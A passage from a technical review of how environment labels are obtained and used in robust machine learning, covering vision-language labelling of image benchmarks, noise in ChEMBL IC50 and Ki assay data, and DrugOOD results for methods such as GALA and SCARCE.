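| IRM | 60.5 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| Group DRO | 54.0 | 56.3 | 45.1 | 58.1 |
| DFR | 46.3 | 84.1 | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| Rank2Replace | 63.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

On CelebA, DFR reached 84.05% and Rank2Replace only 60.93%. Rank2Replace works best when the evidence and the misleading feature are in different parts of the picture, as with a bird and its background. Hair colour is harder to separate from signs of gender, because hair also has a length and a style. A human annotator found clear evidence of hair colour in the top slot of 37 out of 40 CelebA images, so the ranking usually preserves the hair. Rank2Replace probably does poorly on CelebA because the ranking preserves signs of gender too.

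DFR's results vary even more, from 84.1% on CelebA to 46.3% on Waterbirds. Feng and colleagues refitted its last layer on a fifth of the training images, not on a separate validation set. That fifth contains about 280 blond men for CelebA, but about 11 waterbirds on land and 210 on water for Waterbirds. If Qwen3-VL mistook 5% of those water backgrounds for land, about half of the images labeled as waterbirds on land would actually show water.

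The set-up also makes methods with environment labels look weaker than they can be. Group DRO scored 54.0% on Waterbirds here, compared with 91.4% in the earlier comparison with JTT. Feng and colleagues trained only a small network on frozen features and selected models by a score that needs only class labels. These choices suit a study of methods without group labels, and they apply equally to Rank2Replace. But because of them, Rank2Replace's lead over methods with true labels doesn't show that it would beat those methods at their best.

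### When a model can name the environment

Each prompt in these experiments specified which attribute to label and listed the possible answers, such as "land" and "water", so the vision-language models did not discover the environments themselves. For CelebA, the attribute was a person's apparent gender, and Lokhande and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of guess about a sensitive attribute. Machine labelling saves the work of checking each image, but somebody still has to decide beforehand what to check for.

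Feng and colleagues also tested DRO-B2T, a method that tries to find the environment names itself. It looks for words that appear in descriptions of misclassified images, then uses a model that compares text with pictures to split the training images into two sets. Group DRO with these inferred groups had a worst-group accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 53.4% when Qwen3-VL chose from the listed environments. But the keywords for Waterbirds and CelebA came from earlier work. On NICO++, where Feng and colleagues searched for keywords themselves, accuracy was about one point lower than with the listed environments. The search also relies on the classifier's mistakes, so it still depends on the assumption that an ordinary model learns the spurious feature first.

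Naming the environment is harder when the categories overlap. NICO++ includes "autumn", "grass", "rock" and "outdoor", and a photograph of a dog on a lawn in October could fit several of these, so a model might choose a reasonable label that differs from the recorded one.

A model that labels environments well may be poor at finding the evidence for a class. MiniCPM-V4.5 produced the best labels for DFR, but when it ranked the slots for Rank2Replace, worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 63% to 65% for the other four models.

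A model that recognises both the environment and the object could also classify the object directly. Qwen3-VL reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% this way, higher than any of the five methods with true environment labels, so the main reason to train a smaller classifier is speed. Qwen3-VL took 135 milliseconds per image, while a version of Rank2Replace that uses the vision-language model only during training took 2.4 milliseconds and reached 65.5%.

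None of this helps when the environment leaves no recognisable trace in the input. A model can detect from a photo whether a bird is standing in a forest, but it can't infer from a molecule's structure which assay measured its activity.

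## What environment labels cost in drug-activity records

An *assay* is a laboratory test of how strongly a compound acts on a target, usually a protein. To predict drug activity, researchers train models on the pooled results of many assays. The input is a molecule's structure, and the class label is usually "active" or "inactive". Laboratories run their tests under different conditions, so the assay is a natural choice of environment, but labeling the environments requires a record of which assay produced each result.

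### Why two correct measurements can disagree

IC50 and Ki values are two of the largest classes of public data on drug activity. The *IC50* is the concentration of a compound that halves a biological response, such as an enzyme's reaction. *Ki* measures how tightly the compound binds to a protein. Lower values of either mean a stronger effect. Chemists usually put them on a negative logarithmic scale, where 1,000 nanomolar (nM) becomes 6 and 100 nM becomes 7. A difference of 0.3 log units is a factor of two.

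In principle, Ki depends only on the compound and the protein, whereas IC50 also depends on the experiment. In many assays the compound competes with the enzyme's normal substrate, so more substrate means that more of the compound is needed. In the simplest case, the Cheng–Prusoff equation gives

$$\text{IC}_{50} = K_i\left(1 + \frac{[S]}{K_m}\right),$$

where $[S]$ is the substrate concentration and $K_m$ is a constant for that enzyme and substrate. Take a compound with a Ki of 100 nM. A laboratory that sets $[S]$ equal to $K_m$ will measure an IC50 of 200 nM, and one that uses 19 times as much substrate will measure 2,000 nM. If "active" means below 1,000 nM, the compound is active in one laboratory and inactive in the other, although neither has made a mistake.

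*An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* (2026) adds the mechanism of inhibition, the incubation time and the assay format to the factors that affect the relationship between Ki and IC50. It still pooled Ki and IC50 records, after excluding 49 pairs of values that differed by more than one log unit. This check works only for compounds with both measurements.

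### Many small assays in one database

ChEMBL is a large public database of drug-activity measurements. Its curators extract every activity measurement from seven medicinal chemistry journals and a selection from many others (Zdrazil, Felix and colleagues, 2023, *The ChEMBL Database in 2023*). Laboratories also deposit data directly. Release 33 has over 20.3 million measurements of 2.4 million compounds from more than 1.6 million assays, or about 13 measurements per assay.

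Most IC50 assays include too few compounds to train a model on. In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, Landrum and Riniker (2024) count more than 85,000 IC50 assays in ChEMBL release 32, of which over 60,000 have fewer than 10 compounds and only 54 have more than 500. Researchers therefore merge assays that share a target. hERG, a common target, has 2,020 IC50 assays.

### Computed, recorded and reconstructed labels

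Some environment labels can be computed from the molecule, such as its scaffold or its number of atoms. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses groups of scaffolds as environments and treats each assay as a separate prediction task. *MOTIF* (2026) labels materials by prompting a language model once to classify their spacer cations (ions that separate a material's layers) along nine chemical axes, such as size and flexibility. It then keeps only the partitions that improve on a baseline in a test using the training data. Computed labels cost almost nothing per molecule, but someone has to choose among the possible partitions. Because these labels describe the molecule rather than the measurement, a compound tested in two laboratories has the same scaffold label both times.

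Other labels, such as the assay, plate or batch, come from the experiment itself. As in microscopy, the experimenter already knows them and only has to record them. ChEMBL stores an assay identifier with its measurements, and this identifier carries a lot of information. *Probabilistic Random Forest improves bioactivity predictions close to the classification threshold* (2021) found that repeated measurements of the same compound on the same protein had a typical standard deviation of 0.04 log units within an assay and 0.41 across assays.

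Both kinds can divide the data too finely. In the strictest IC50 data of the DrugOOD benchmark, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), the 95,236 records fall into 1,324 assays (an average of 72 records each), 34,807 scaffolds (fewer than 3 each) or 251 molecule sizes (379 each).

Combining assays into larger environments requires knowing which assays are equivalent, meaning that they used the same form of the protein and similar conditions. ChEMBL has no field for this, so somebody must work it out from the database's descriptions or the original papers, which takes most of the effort of labeling environments in drug data.

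### How often merged assays disagree

Landrum and Riniker tested how well a program can do this reconstruction. Reading every paper would be most reliable, but they consider it infeasible at this scale, so they looked for compounds that appear in two assays on the same target and compared the two values. They took 0.3 log units as the expected experimental error.

They merged assays in two ways. Minimal curation required only the same target. It also removed pairs of values that were identical, which were probably copied from an earlier paper, and pairs that differed by exactly 3 log units, which were probably copied with the wrong unit. Maximal curation added several conditions:

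- The two assays must come from different papers, since a paper with two assays on one target has usually changed something between them.
- Neither may involve a mutant protein.
- Both must have ChEMBL's highest confidence score for the target, a dated source document and at most 100 compounds.
- Their recorded metadata must match, including the assay type, organism, tissue, cell type and cell fraction.

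| Measure and curation | Compounds compared | Differ by more than 0.3 (%) | Differ by more than 1.0 (%) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC50, minimal | 38,022 | 64 | 27 | 0.51 |
| IC50, maximal | 340 | 48 | 13 | 0.71 |
| Ki, minimal | 7,734 | 67 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Ki, maximal | 2,434 | 69 | 32 | 0.27 |
| Ki, maximal, suspect assays removed | 115 | 58 | 25 | 0.67 |

With minimal curation, almost 65% of the IC50 pairs differed by more than the expected error, and 27% differed by more than a factor of ten. Maximal curation lowered these figures to 48% and 13%. Kendall's τ measures how consistently two assays rank compounds in the same order. If there are no ties, a rise in τ from 0.51 to 0.71 means that the assays agree on which of two compounds is stronger about 86% of the time, up from 76%.

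The disagreement also affects class labels. When Landrum and Riniker divided the compounds into active and inactive at 1,000 nM, the correlation between the two assays' labels rose from 0.57 to 0.87 with maximal curation. If half of the compounds are active, the assays disagree about roughly one compound in five before curation and one in fifteen after it. Merging assays while ignoring their conditions therefore produces wrong class labels. In the bird and face experiments, wrong class labels harmed even methods that had correct group labels.

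Nearly half of the IC50 pairs still differ by more than the expected error after maximal curation. One likely reason is that the metadata fields don't include the substrate concentration, which caused the two laboratories' results to differ in the example above.

The Ki results were surprising because chemists expect Ki to be more comparable across laboratories than IC50. Maximal curation made the agreement worse. Landrum and Riniker traced much of the problem to 32 assays of one enzyme, human carbonic anhydrase I, which share a corresponding author and report inconsistent values for many of the same compounds. Agreement improved after they removed 239 related assays. All of these assays had passed the automatic checks, and confirming the problem required going back to the original papers.

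### How much data the matching removes

Maximal curation removed 99% of the IC50 comparisons, but this overstates the loss of training data. A comparison needs a compound that appears in two matching assays, whereas a compound measured only once can still be used for training. Landrum and Riniker therefore also counted the merged datasets that remained. Minimal curation gave 80 targets, each with at least 20 IC50 assays and 1,000 compounds. Maximal curation left 34 IC50 datasets with at least 500 compounds from at least 14 assays each. The two counts use different size limits, so they don't give an exact percentage, but the loss is much smaller than 99%.

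### The 2013 verdict of "moderate" noise

An earlier study appears to contradict these findings. Kalliokoski, Kramer and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* that mixing IC50 values from different assays adds only a moderate amount of noise. They started with 616,555 values from an older release of ChEMBL and kept only repeated measurements from papers with no authors in common, which left 20,356 pairs.

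Kalliokoski and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.68 log units for a single measurement. The difference between two measurements contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is $0.68 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.96$. A normal distribution with this spread would put about 30% of the differences above one log unit. Kalliokoski and colleagues found roughly 30%, close to the 27% that Landrum and Riniker found.

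The two papers differ mainly in what they compare the noise with. Kalliokoski and colleagues called it moderate because its standard deviation was only about 25% larger than for Ki. This standard is easy to meet, because the carbonic anhydrase assays show that public Ki records can also be very noisy. Landrum and Riniker used the expected experimental error, and by that standard the noise in mixed data is large. Repeated in-house measurements of two reference compounds at Kalliokoski and colleagues' employer had standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.22. Variation of that size would account for a tenth or less of the variance in the mixed data.

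The two studies also concerned different uses of the data. Kalliokoski and colleagues thought mixed data was good enough for large-scale screening models, in which errors partly cancel out, but not for conclusions that depend on a few measurements. They could not test whether matching the assay conditions would help, because ChEMBL's descriptions were too brief and the original papers often left out the details too.

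Some of the disagreement comes from annotation errors rather than assay conditions, and even a perfect environment label would not correct those errors. When Kalliokoski and colleagues checked a sample of pairs by hand, they found that mistakes such as a wrong unit or the wrong type of receptor caused most differences above 2.5 log units.

### Comparing compounds within each assay

If an assay's conditions shift all its results by a similar amount, one can remove the shift without knowing what caused it. Nelen, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Matched pairs demonstrate robustness against inter-assay variability*, tested this idea on pairs of structurally similar compounds. They compared each pair's difference in potency in one assay with the same pair's difference in another.

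A simple model shows when this should help. Let the measured value of compound $i$ in assay $a$ be

$$y_{ia} = t_i + b_a + \varepsilon_{ia},$$

where $t_i$ is the compound's true potency, $b_a$ is the assay's shift, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and $\varepsilon_{ia}$ is independent random error, with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Comparing one compound across two assays gives a difference with variance $2\sigma_b^2 + 2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Comparing the differences between two compounds cancels the shifts but brings in four random errors, so the variance is $4\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The second comparison is more consistent only if the shifts vary more than the random errors do.

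The results suggest that paired differences agree more often than direct measurements do. With minimal curation, 12–15% of the paired differences disagreed by more than one log unit, compared with 27–30% of the direct measurements. (The ranges cover IC50 and Ki, and Nelen and colleagues excluded all carbonic anhydrase data from the Ki figures.) Maximal curation lowered the share to 6–8% but cut the number of IC50 comparisons from 372,683 to 1,773.

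Calculating the difference in potency between compounds in the same assay requires only the assay identifier, which ChEMBL supplies. Using the identifier alone did about as well as maximal curation did for direct IC50 values, where 13% differed by more than one log unit. Researchers who can work with relative potencies may therefore not need to work out which assays are equivalent. But they can't tell from a difference alone whether a compound is below a fixed threshold such as 1,000 nM, so they can't use it to assign the usual class label.

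### How closely the metadata must match

Requiring ten metadata fields to match splits the data into many small groups. *CAPRICHO* (Araripe, Seal and colleagues, 2026) grouped measurements by only two fields, assay type and cell type, and removed records with signs of poor quality. For Ki, 9.1% of the remaining comparisons differed by more than one log unit and τ was 0.75, better than Landrum and Riniker's final result. For IC50, the figures were 16.7% and 0.60, somewhat worse than with the stricter matching.

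Araripe and colleagues conclude that coarser groups retain more data without making assays less comparable. The IC50 figures support this less well than the Ki figures. Because the two studies used different filters, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the matching. Nelen and colleagues also tried settings between minimal and maximal, and found none that consistently improved both IC50 and Ki. Most either recovered little data or added a lot of noise.

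All these estimates also depend on a small part of the data. Only 2.1% of Araripe and colleagues' IC50 data points and 5.0% of their Ki data points came from more than one assay. Nobody can check the remaining data this way, so the agreement among these points has to serve as an estimate for the rest.

In another of their examples, a label can be easy to reconstruct for some records and impossible to obtain for others. Caco-2 assays measure how easily a compound passes through a layer of intestinal cells. The compound can travel in the direction of absorption or in the opposite direction, and the two results mean different things. When Araripe and colleagues mixed the directions, the rank correlation between assays was 0.49. Separating the directions and removing some flagged records raised it to 0.69 for one direction and 0.68 for the other.

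Araripe and colleagues found the direction by searching the assay descriptions for phrases such as "A to B", which takes very little work. But 2,065 of the 6,477 measurements (32%) had no such phrase, and the researchers left these out of the comparison. To label them, someone would have to look up the original papers, which may not give the direction either.

### Which labels are expensive

Papers on learning from graphs disagree about whether environment labels or class labels are the greater expense. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) calls obtaining true environments "a challenging task in practice" and uses clusters instead. Chen and colleagues describe auxiliary information, the kind that ZIN needs, as often unavailable and expensive to obtain for graphs. By contrast, Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free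 Graph Generalization*, call class labels "the expensive part" and environment information "cheap but rough". (Their "label-free" means that the method learns its features without class labels. It still needs a partition into environments, which it can infer.)

None of them gives a price to support the claim. The studies of assay agreement don't report prices or curation hours either, so only rough comparisons are possible. If checking one assay against its paper took 15 minutes, which is only a guess, checking the 2,020 assays for hERG would take about 500 hours.

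Yao and colleagues are right about computed labels. A program can find the scaffolds of millions of molecules, and the resulting labels are rough because so many scaffolds are nearly unique. They are also right about recorded labels in a new experiment, since each class label requires a laboratory test and the name of the assay comes with the result.

The claim that environments are hard to obtain fits reconstructed labels much better. Working out which published assays are equivalent takes either expert reading or automatic matching that discards a lot of data, and some of the necessary details were never published. But Chen and colleagues' remark about auxiliary information is too broad for drug records. ChEMBL's literature data run from 1974 to 2022, and Zdrazil and colleagues recommend them for analyses that need a time dimension. The year of publication is therefore available without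 extra work, although nobody has shown that it meets ZIN's conditions.

Yao and colleagues go further and say that DrugOOD's training data offer no usable environments, partly because they contain thousands of assays with few records each. The number of assays and their size depend on the version. The broadest IC50 version has 29,938 assays with an average of 19 records each, while the strictest has 1,324 with an average of 72. They also reject molecule size because it is continuous, but it is a whole number of atoms that one could easily divide into ranges.

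The two costs are also harder to separate in public data than this dispute suggests. Anyone can download ChEMBL's measurements for free, so users don't pay for the laboratory work behind the class labels. But they still have to find out which measurements they can safely combine, and without that information many of the class labels will be wrong.

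## Predicting molecular activity with given and inferred environments

DrugOOD is a benchmark for predicting drug activity in environments that a model hasn't trained on. Ji and colleagues built it from ChEMBL, using assays, scaffolds and molecule sizes as the environments. Every molecule has an environment label, so researchers can test whether training with the labels improves predictions.

### The task and its splits

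In DrugOOD's simpler task, the model predicts from a molecule's structure alone whether it is active. The cut-off for activity is the median measurement if that lies between 4 and 6 on the negative logarithmic scale, and 5 otherwise. If a molecule has several measurements, Ji and colleagues average them before splitting the data, even when the measurements concern different proteins. This averaging seems to be why, for the strictest IC50 data, the simpler task has 95,236 molecules while a second task, which also takes the protein as input, has 120,498 molecule-protein pairs.

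Assays are difficult to use as environments when the model's input leaves out the protein. A compound may block one enzyme and have no effect on another, so the same structure can be active in one assay and inactive in another. An invariant learner is designed to find features that have the same relation to the class in every assay, but no feature of the molecule alone does so exactly.

The benchmark has three noise levels, which differ in how strictly Ji and colleagues filtered the records.

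| Noise level | Molecules per assay | Confidence that the target is right | Type of target | IC50 molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 50–3,000 | 9 (the highest score) | Single protein | 95,236 |
| Refined | 32–5,000 | 3 or more | Protein, complex or family | 266,522 |
| General | 10–5,000 | Any | Any | 568,556 |

The looser levels also admit more inexact measurements, such as "greater than 10,000 nM".

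Ji and colleagues wanted the test environments to differ as much as possible from the training ones, so they sorted the environments and divided them in order. For the assay split, the largest assays go into the training set, which in the core IC50 data has 34,179 molecules from 311 assays, an average of 110 per assay. The validation set has the next 314 assays, which average 61 molecules, and the test set has the smallest assays, which average 28. (The paper also gives the number of test assays as 314, but 19,302 test molecules at 27.6 per assay make about 699, which is the number needed to reach the total of 1,324 assays.) For the scaffold and size splits, they sorted by the size of the molecules. They also held back some molecules from the training environments to test the model on environments it had already seen.

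### Scores with and without the labels

Each score is an area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing scores 50%. The table averages the IC50 results over the three noise levels. CORAL and domain-adversarial training both make features similar across environments. Mixup trains on blends of two random examples and uses no environment labels.

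| Method | Environment labels in training | Assay split (%) | Scaffold split (%) | Size split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, tested on familiar environments | No | 88.0 | 86.2 | 91.1 |
| ERM | No | 71.5 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Mixup | No | 71.1 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| CORAL | Yes | 70.9 | 67.6 | 60.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 70.8 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| IRM | Yes | 70.0 | 65.6 | 59.2 |
| Domain-adversarial training | Yes | 67.5 | 65.5 | 65.0 |

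(Ji and colleagues' table of methods seems to have its column headings in the wrong order. All nine of its ERM scores also appear in their comparison of familiar and new environments, and the averages here use the headings from that comparison.)

ERM lost 15 to 25 points in new environments, which is roughly half its advantage over guessing. Cleaner data did not help much. On the assay split, ERM scored 72.0% with core data, 72.7% with refined data and 69.9% with general data.

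Each of the four methods that used environment labels scored below ERM on all nine datasets, by 0.2 to 10.5 points. Ji and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods show "no clear improvement" over ERM, which understates these deficits.

They suggest two reasons. The methods were designed for images and text, which differ from molecular graphs, and they need plenty of data per environment, whereas DrugOOD has many environments with few molecules each. The second reason fits only part of the results. Size-based environments have by far the most molecules on average, so the size split should have been the easiest for methods that use environment labels. But CORAL, Group DRO and IRM did worst there, 6 to 8 points below ERM. Only domain-adversarial training had its smallest gap to ERM on the size split.

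Another possible reason is that size helps to predict activity. Larger molecules can make more contacts with a protein and often bind more strongly. A method that removes all information about size from the features would also remove some of the evidence about activity. This is the same conflict between alignment and prediction as in the toy problem with $X_1$, but nobody has tested whether it explains the DrugOOD scores.

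ERM also benefited from the labels indirectly, because Ji and colleagues chose hyperparameters and stopping points using validation data from assays, scaffolds or sizes missing from the training set. Building such a validation set requires environment labels. The results therefore show that the labels didn't help in training, but not how much they helped in selecting the ERM model.

### When an environment is a single molecule

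Before DrugOOD, *Adaptive Invariance for Molecule Property Prediction* (Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2020) pointed out that IRM's condition becomes vacuous if every molecule has its own scaffold. IRM has to compare environments, and a single molecule is not enough for a comparison. One could merge scaffolds into broader families, but would have to decide how broad to make them.

Jin and colleagues replaced the thousands of scaffolds with two environments that each contain every molecule, so neither is small. They trained a classifier to recognise each molecule's scaffold from its features, then shifted the features in the direction that made this classifier less accurate. One environment uses the original features and the other uses the shifted ones. The activity predictor must be optimal in both, which discourages it from relying on information that identifies the scaffold.

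They trained on more than 290,000 molecules tested in a laboratory against an enzyme of the first SARS virus, and evaluated the model on two sets of compounds tested against SARS-CoV-2. Its AUROC was 8–16% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method's. One test set has only 48 drugs, 27 of them active, so an AUROC near 70% has a standard error of about 7 points. Even so, this is a rare case in which scaffold labels appear to have helped a molecular model.

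### MoleOOD, GIL and GALA

Other methods aim to infer better environments than the recorded ones. MoleOOD treats the environment as a hidden variable, which one network infers from a molecule and its class label. It then uses the inferred environments to train an invariant predictor. GIL first divides each graph into a part estimated to determine the class and a remainder. It then clusters the remainders, on the assumption that they reflect the environment, and uses the clusters as environments.

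MoleOOD's environments depend on the class label, so the partition may partly encode the class, a risk Lin and colleagues described for EIIL. GIL's environments depend on first identifying roughly the right invariant part of each molecule. If GIL confuses that part with the rest at the start, it will cluster molecules by the feature it should keep.

Chen and colleagues report that, in their experiments, MoleOOD and GIL failed to infer faithful environments and did worse than ERM. GREA, which invents new environments by recombining parts of different graphs, performed only about as well as ERM.

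Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA, uses an assistant model trained with ERM to sort the graphs, as in the earlier discussion of coloured digits. It does not try to identify the environments. They illustrate the method with graphs classified by whether they contain a "house" or a "cycle". In the training data, houses are usually attached to a grid and cycles to a hexagon.

1. The assistant learns the attachments, so it predicts "house" for any graph with a grid and "cycle" for any graph with a hexagon.
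2. GALA puts the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly in one set and the rest in another. Houses with grids go into the first set and houses with hexagons into the second.
3. GALA trains the final model to give similar representations to graphs of the same class from opposite sets. A house with a grid and a house with a hexagon have only the house in common, so the model learns to extract the house.

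The two sets are much the same as the environments EIIL would infer from a reference model that relies entirely on the attachments. The main difference is that GALA uses the sets to pair up graphs, while EIIL gives them to an invariant learner such as IRM. As reported earlier, GALA scored far higher than EIIL on the graph version of Coloured MNIST. Chen and colleagues tested GALA on 12 datasets, including some from DrugOOD, and report improvements of up to 30%.

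The sorting is harder for drug records than for houses and grids because many of the class labels are wrong. With minimal curation, two IC50 assays give different classes for roughly one compound in five. If errors in the two assays are independent, about 11% of the individual labels are wrong. If the assistant predicts the true class of 85% of the molecules, and its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the records, its predictions would differ from the recorded class for about 23% of the molecules. In about two out of five of these cases, the assistant would be right and the record wrong, and GALA would pair the molecule with others of the wrong class.

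### How SCARCE weakens environment features

SCARCE, which Yao and colleagues proposed in October 2026, avoids noisy class labels for most of its training by using no class labels until the final step.

It starts with a *variational graph autoencoder*, in which an encoder network turns a molecule's graph into a list of numbers and a decoder is trained to rebuild the graph from those numbers. For the decoder to do this well, the encoder has to keep most of what distinguishes one molecule from another, whether or not it affects activity.

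A second network, the adversary, then learns to tell from these numbers which of $K$ environments a molecule belongs to. The encoder continues training, now with two goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VGAE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k.$$

The first term is the loss for rebuilding the graph. In the second, $p_k$ is the probability the adversary gives to environment $k$, and the formula shows the loss for one molecule. The second term is lowest when the adversary gives every environment the same probability. With four environments, it is 1.39 if the adversary gives each 25%, and 3.46 if it gives one 97% and the others 1% each. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the encoder to make the adversary's probabilities more equal.

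Finally, Yao and colleagues freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to a small number of molecules with class labels.

Domain-adversarial training also confuses an adversary, and it scored below ERM on all nine DrugOOD datasets above. Yao and colleagues argue that SCARCE doesn't erase the environment information but shrinks it. Suppose one direction $u$ in the features separates the environments, and training multiplies the features along it by $\varepsilon$, a number between 0 and 1. The final classifier pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of its squared weights. In terms of the weights $v$ that it effectively puts on the original features, the penalty becomes

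$$\lambda\Big[\|v\|^2 + (\varepsilon^{-2} - 1)\,(v^\top u)^2\Big].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for example, the classifier must double its weight on the shrunken direction to use it as much as before, which quadruples the penalty on that weight. It can still use that direction if nothing else predicts the class, but otherwise it will rely more on other evidence. Without a penalty ($\lambda = 0$), it doubles the weight and the shrinking has no effect.

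This helps only if $u$ is separate from the direction that determines the class. In a small example where the two coincide, Yao and colleagues calculate that shrinking $u$ to a tenth raises the squared error from 0.667 to 0.864. SCARCE trains the encoder without class labels, so it can't detect whether the two coincide.

They also prove that the autoencoder must retain both the invariant and the spurious information if its loss for rebuilding the whole graph is smaller than the uncertainty in each kind of information. This condition is demanding. If the spurious part were one of five equally likely shapes, that uncertainty would be at most $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is a very low loss for a graph with dozens of atoms and bonds. The experiments provide better support than the theorem. On GOOD-Motif, a set of synthetic graphs, a linear classifier could read the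 invariant feature from the autoencoder's output after only ten passes through the data.

### SCARCE with given environments

On GOOD-Motif, SCARCE uses the environment labels provided with the dataset. Each graph consists of a small motif that determines its class, attached to a base graph whose shape varies with the environment.

SCARCE reached 69.6% accuracy on new environments. The same autoencoder without the adversary reached 65.9%, and ERM, which used class labels throughout training, reached 53.0%. RGCL, which uses class labels only for its final classifier and does not use the environment labels, reached 70.1%.

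The 3.7-point gain from the adversary depends on its settings. Yao and colleagues list ten combinations of $\beta$ and another setting. Seven score below the plain autoencoder, the lowest at 53.8%.

A different use of the labels worked much better. Yao and colleagues applied DFR to an autoencoder without an adversary, using combinations of class and environment as the groups, and reached 90.7% accuracy. The main comparison used a different type of network, so the 21-point difference between the two results isn't purely due to DFR. But the autoencoder had evidently learned the motif, and a balanced set of labelled graphs was enough to train the last layer to use it.

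### SCARCE with inferred environments

For DrugOOD, Yao and colleagues inferred the environments. They trained a network called MVGRL without class labels and used it to turn each training molecule into a list of numbers. They then grouped the molecules into between 3 and 20 clusters with k-means and treated each cluster as an environment.

The comparison covers three splits each of IC50 and EC50 measurements, with three amounts of class labels for the final classifier, for a total of 18 settings. The EC50 is the concentration that produces half of a compound's maximum effect. The table gives the average AUROC over the six splits.

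| Method | 5% of class labels | 10% of class labels | 20% of class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without adversary | 55.9 | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| OOD-GCL | 57.1 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| MVGRL | 60.9 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| RGCL | 61.2 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| GraphCL | 61.1 | 62.6 | 63.9 |
| SCARCE | 65.3 | 66.3 | 66.6 |

SCARCE led in 17 of the 18 settings, and MVGRL led by half a point in the other, the IC50 size split with 5% of the labels. SCARCE's average leads over the strongest competitor were 4.1, 3.7 and 2.7 points. Its largest lead was 7.7 points, on the EC50 scaffold split with 5% of the labels. OOD-GCL also infers environments but did worse than GraphCL, which uses none, so inferring environments is not enough by itself to improve results.

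Another set of results in the paper casts some doubt on these margins. Yao and colleagues list the settings with the highest test scores for each split, and these scores are lower than those in the main comparison. For the IC50 assay split with 5% of the labels, the best listed score is 65.7%, compared with 69.5% in the main comparison, even though it comes from the same settings that they say they selected on validation data. Replacing SCARCE's results with the best listed scores reduces its average lead to 1.6, 0.7 and 0.4 points. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of scores differ.

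### Does SCARCE make assay labels unnecessary?

Yao and colleagues justify clustering by claiming that DrugOOD has no usable environment index inside the training split. Every training molecule still has assay, scaffold and size labels, but they consider these labels too fine to use. SCARCE's adversary chooses among $K$ environments, so it needs a manageable number of them with enough molecules in each.

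That objection is fair for scaffolds but weaker for assays. The core IC50 training set has only 311 assays, the largest ones, and the researchers could have trained an adversary to try to tell them apart or merged them by protein. Elsewhere Yao and colleagues go further, writing that for DrugOOD "no environment annotation exists", although Ji and colleagues gave every molecule an environment label and trained four methods on those labels.

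SCARCE's lead is also little evidence of how much true environment labels help, because all its competitors on DrugOOD learned their features without class labels or the recorded environments. The comparison shows that SCARCE learns more useful features than other methods under the same restriction. Testing whether clusters can replace recorded environments would require training SCARCE twice on the same molecules, once with each. Yao and colleagues didn't make this comparison, as they used only given environments on GOOD-Motif and only clusters on DrugOOD.

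The SCARCE experiments on DrugOOD didn't include ERM either. In Ji and colleagues' results, ERM trained on all the class labels scored, at every noise level, at least 69.9% on the IC50 assay split, 67.6% on the scaffold split and 66.1% on the size split. SCARCE scored 69.7%, 65.9% and 63.2% with a fifth of the class labels. Because the two papers used different networks, these results show only that SCARCE comes fairly close to ERM with far fewer class labels. This matters to a laboratory that can't afford many tests, but the saving is in class labels, not environment labels.

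Clusters also can't replace assay labels completely because, like scaffold labels, they don't distinguish two laboratories' results for the same compound.

SCARCE still used environment information indirectly. Yao and colleagues used DrugOOD's validation set to choose the number of clusters, the strength of the adversary and the stopping point. The assay, scaffold and size labels had determined which molecules were in that set, as with ERM in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

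### Modelling the environment's effect

IRM, domain-adversarial training and SCARCE are all designed to reduce the influence of the environment. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (April 2026) proposes estimating that influence instead. The method is meant for cases where the environment affects the class directly, so that no features can make the environment irrelevant. This happens, for example, when hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis.

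The method gives each environment its own shift $\gamma_e$, known as a *random intercept*:

$$P(\text{active} \mid x, e) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x) + \gamma_e)}}, \qquad \gamma_e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

A neural network computes the score $s(x)$ from the molecule's structure. Training fits the network and $\sigma$ together by averaging over all possible shifts for each environment. If nearly all the molecules in one environment are active, a high shift for that environment can account for this without the network relying on the features those molecules share.

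The shift for a new environment is unknown, so the model averages over its possible values. Suppose $s(x) = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$. If the model ignored the shift, it would give the molecule a 73% chance of being active. Averaging lowers this to about 65%. The predicted class stays the same, but the probability reflects the uncertainty about the new environment.

The earlier model of assay noise had a similar shift for each assay, so assays would be natural environments for the method, but the paper uses scaffolds. It takes four of the 128 assays in OGB-MolPCBA, a collection of screening results, and trains a separate model for each, with groups of scaffolds as environments. A scaffold is part of the molecule's structure, so it adds no information about activity once the structure is known. Scaffolds therefore can't have the direct effect that motivates the method, and the shifts can only make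 up for what the network fails to learn from the structure.

The table compares the random-intercept model with ERM and with the best of three invariant methods (IRM and two others). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The last column is calculated for a model that gives every molecule the same probability. It assumes that the share of inactive molecules equals the random-intercept model's accuracy.

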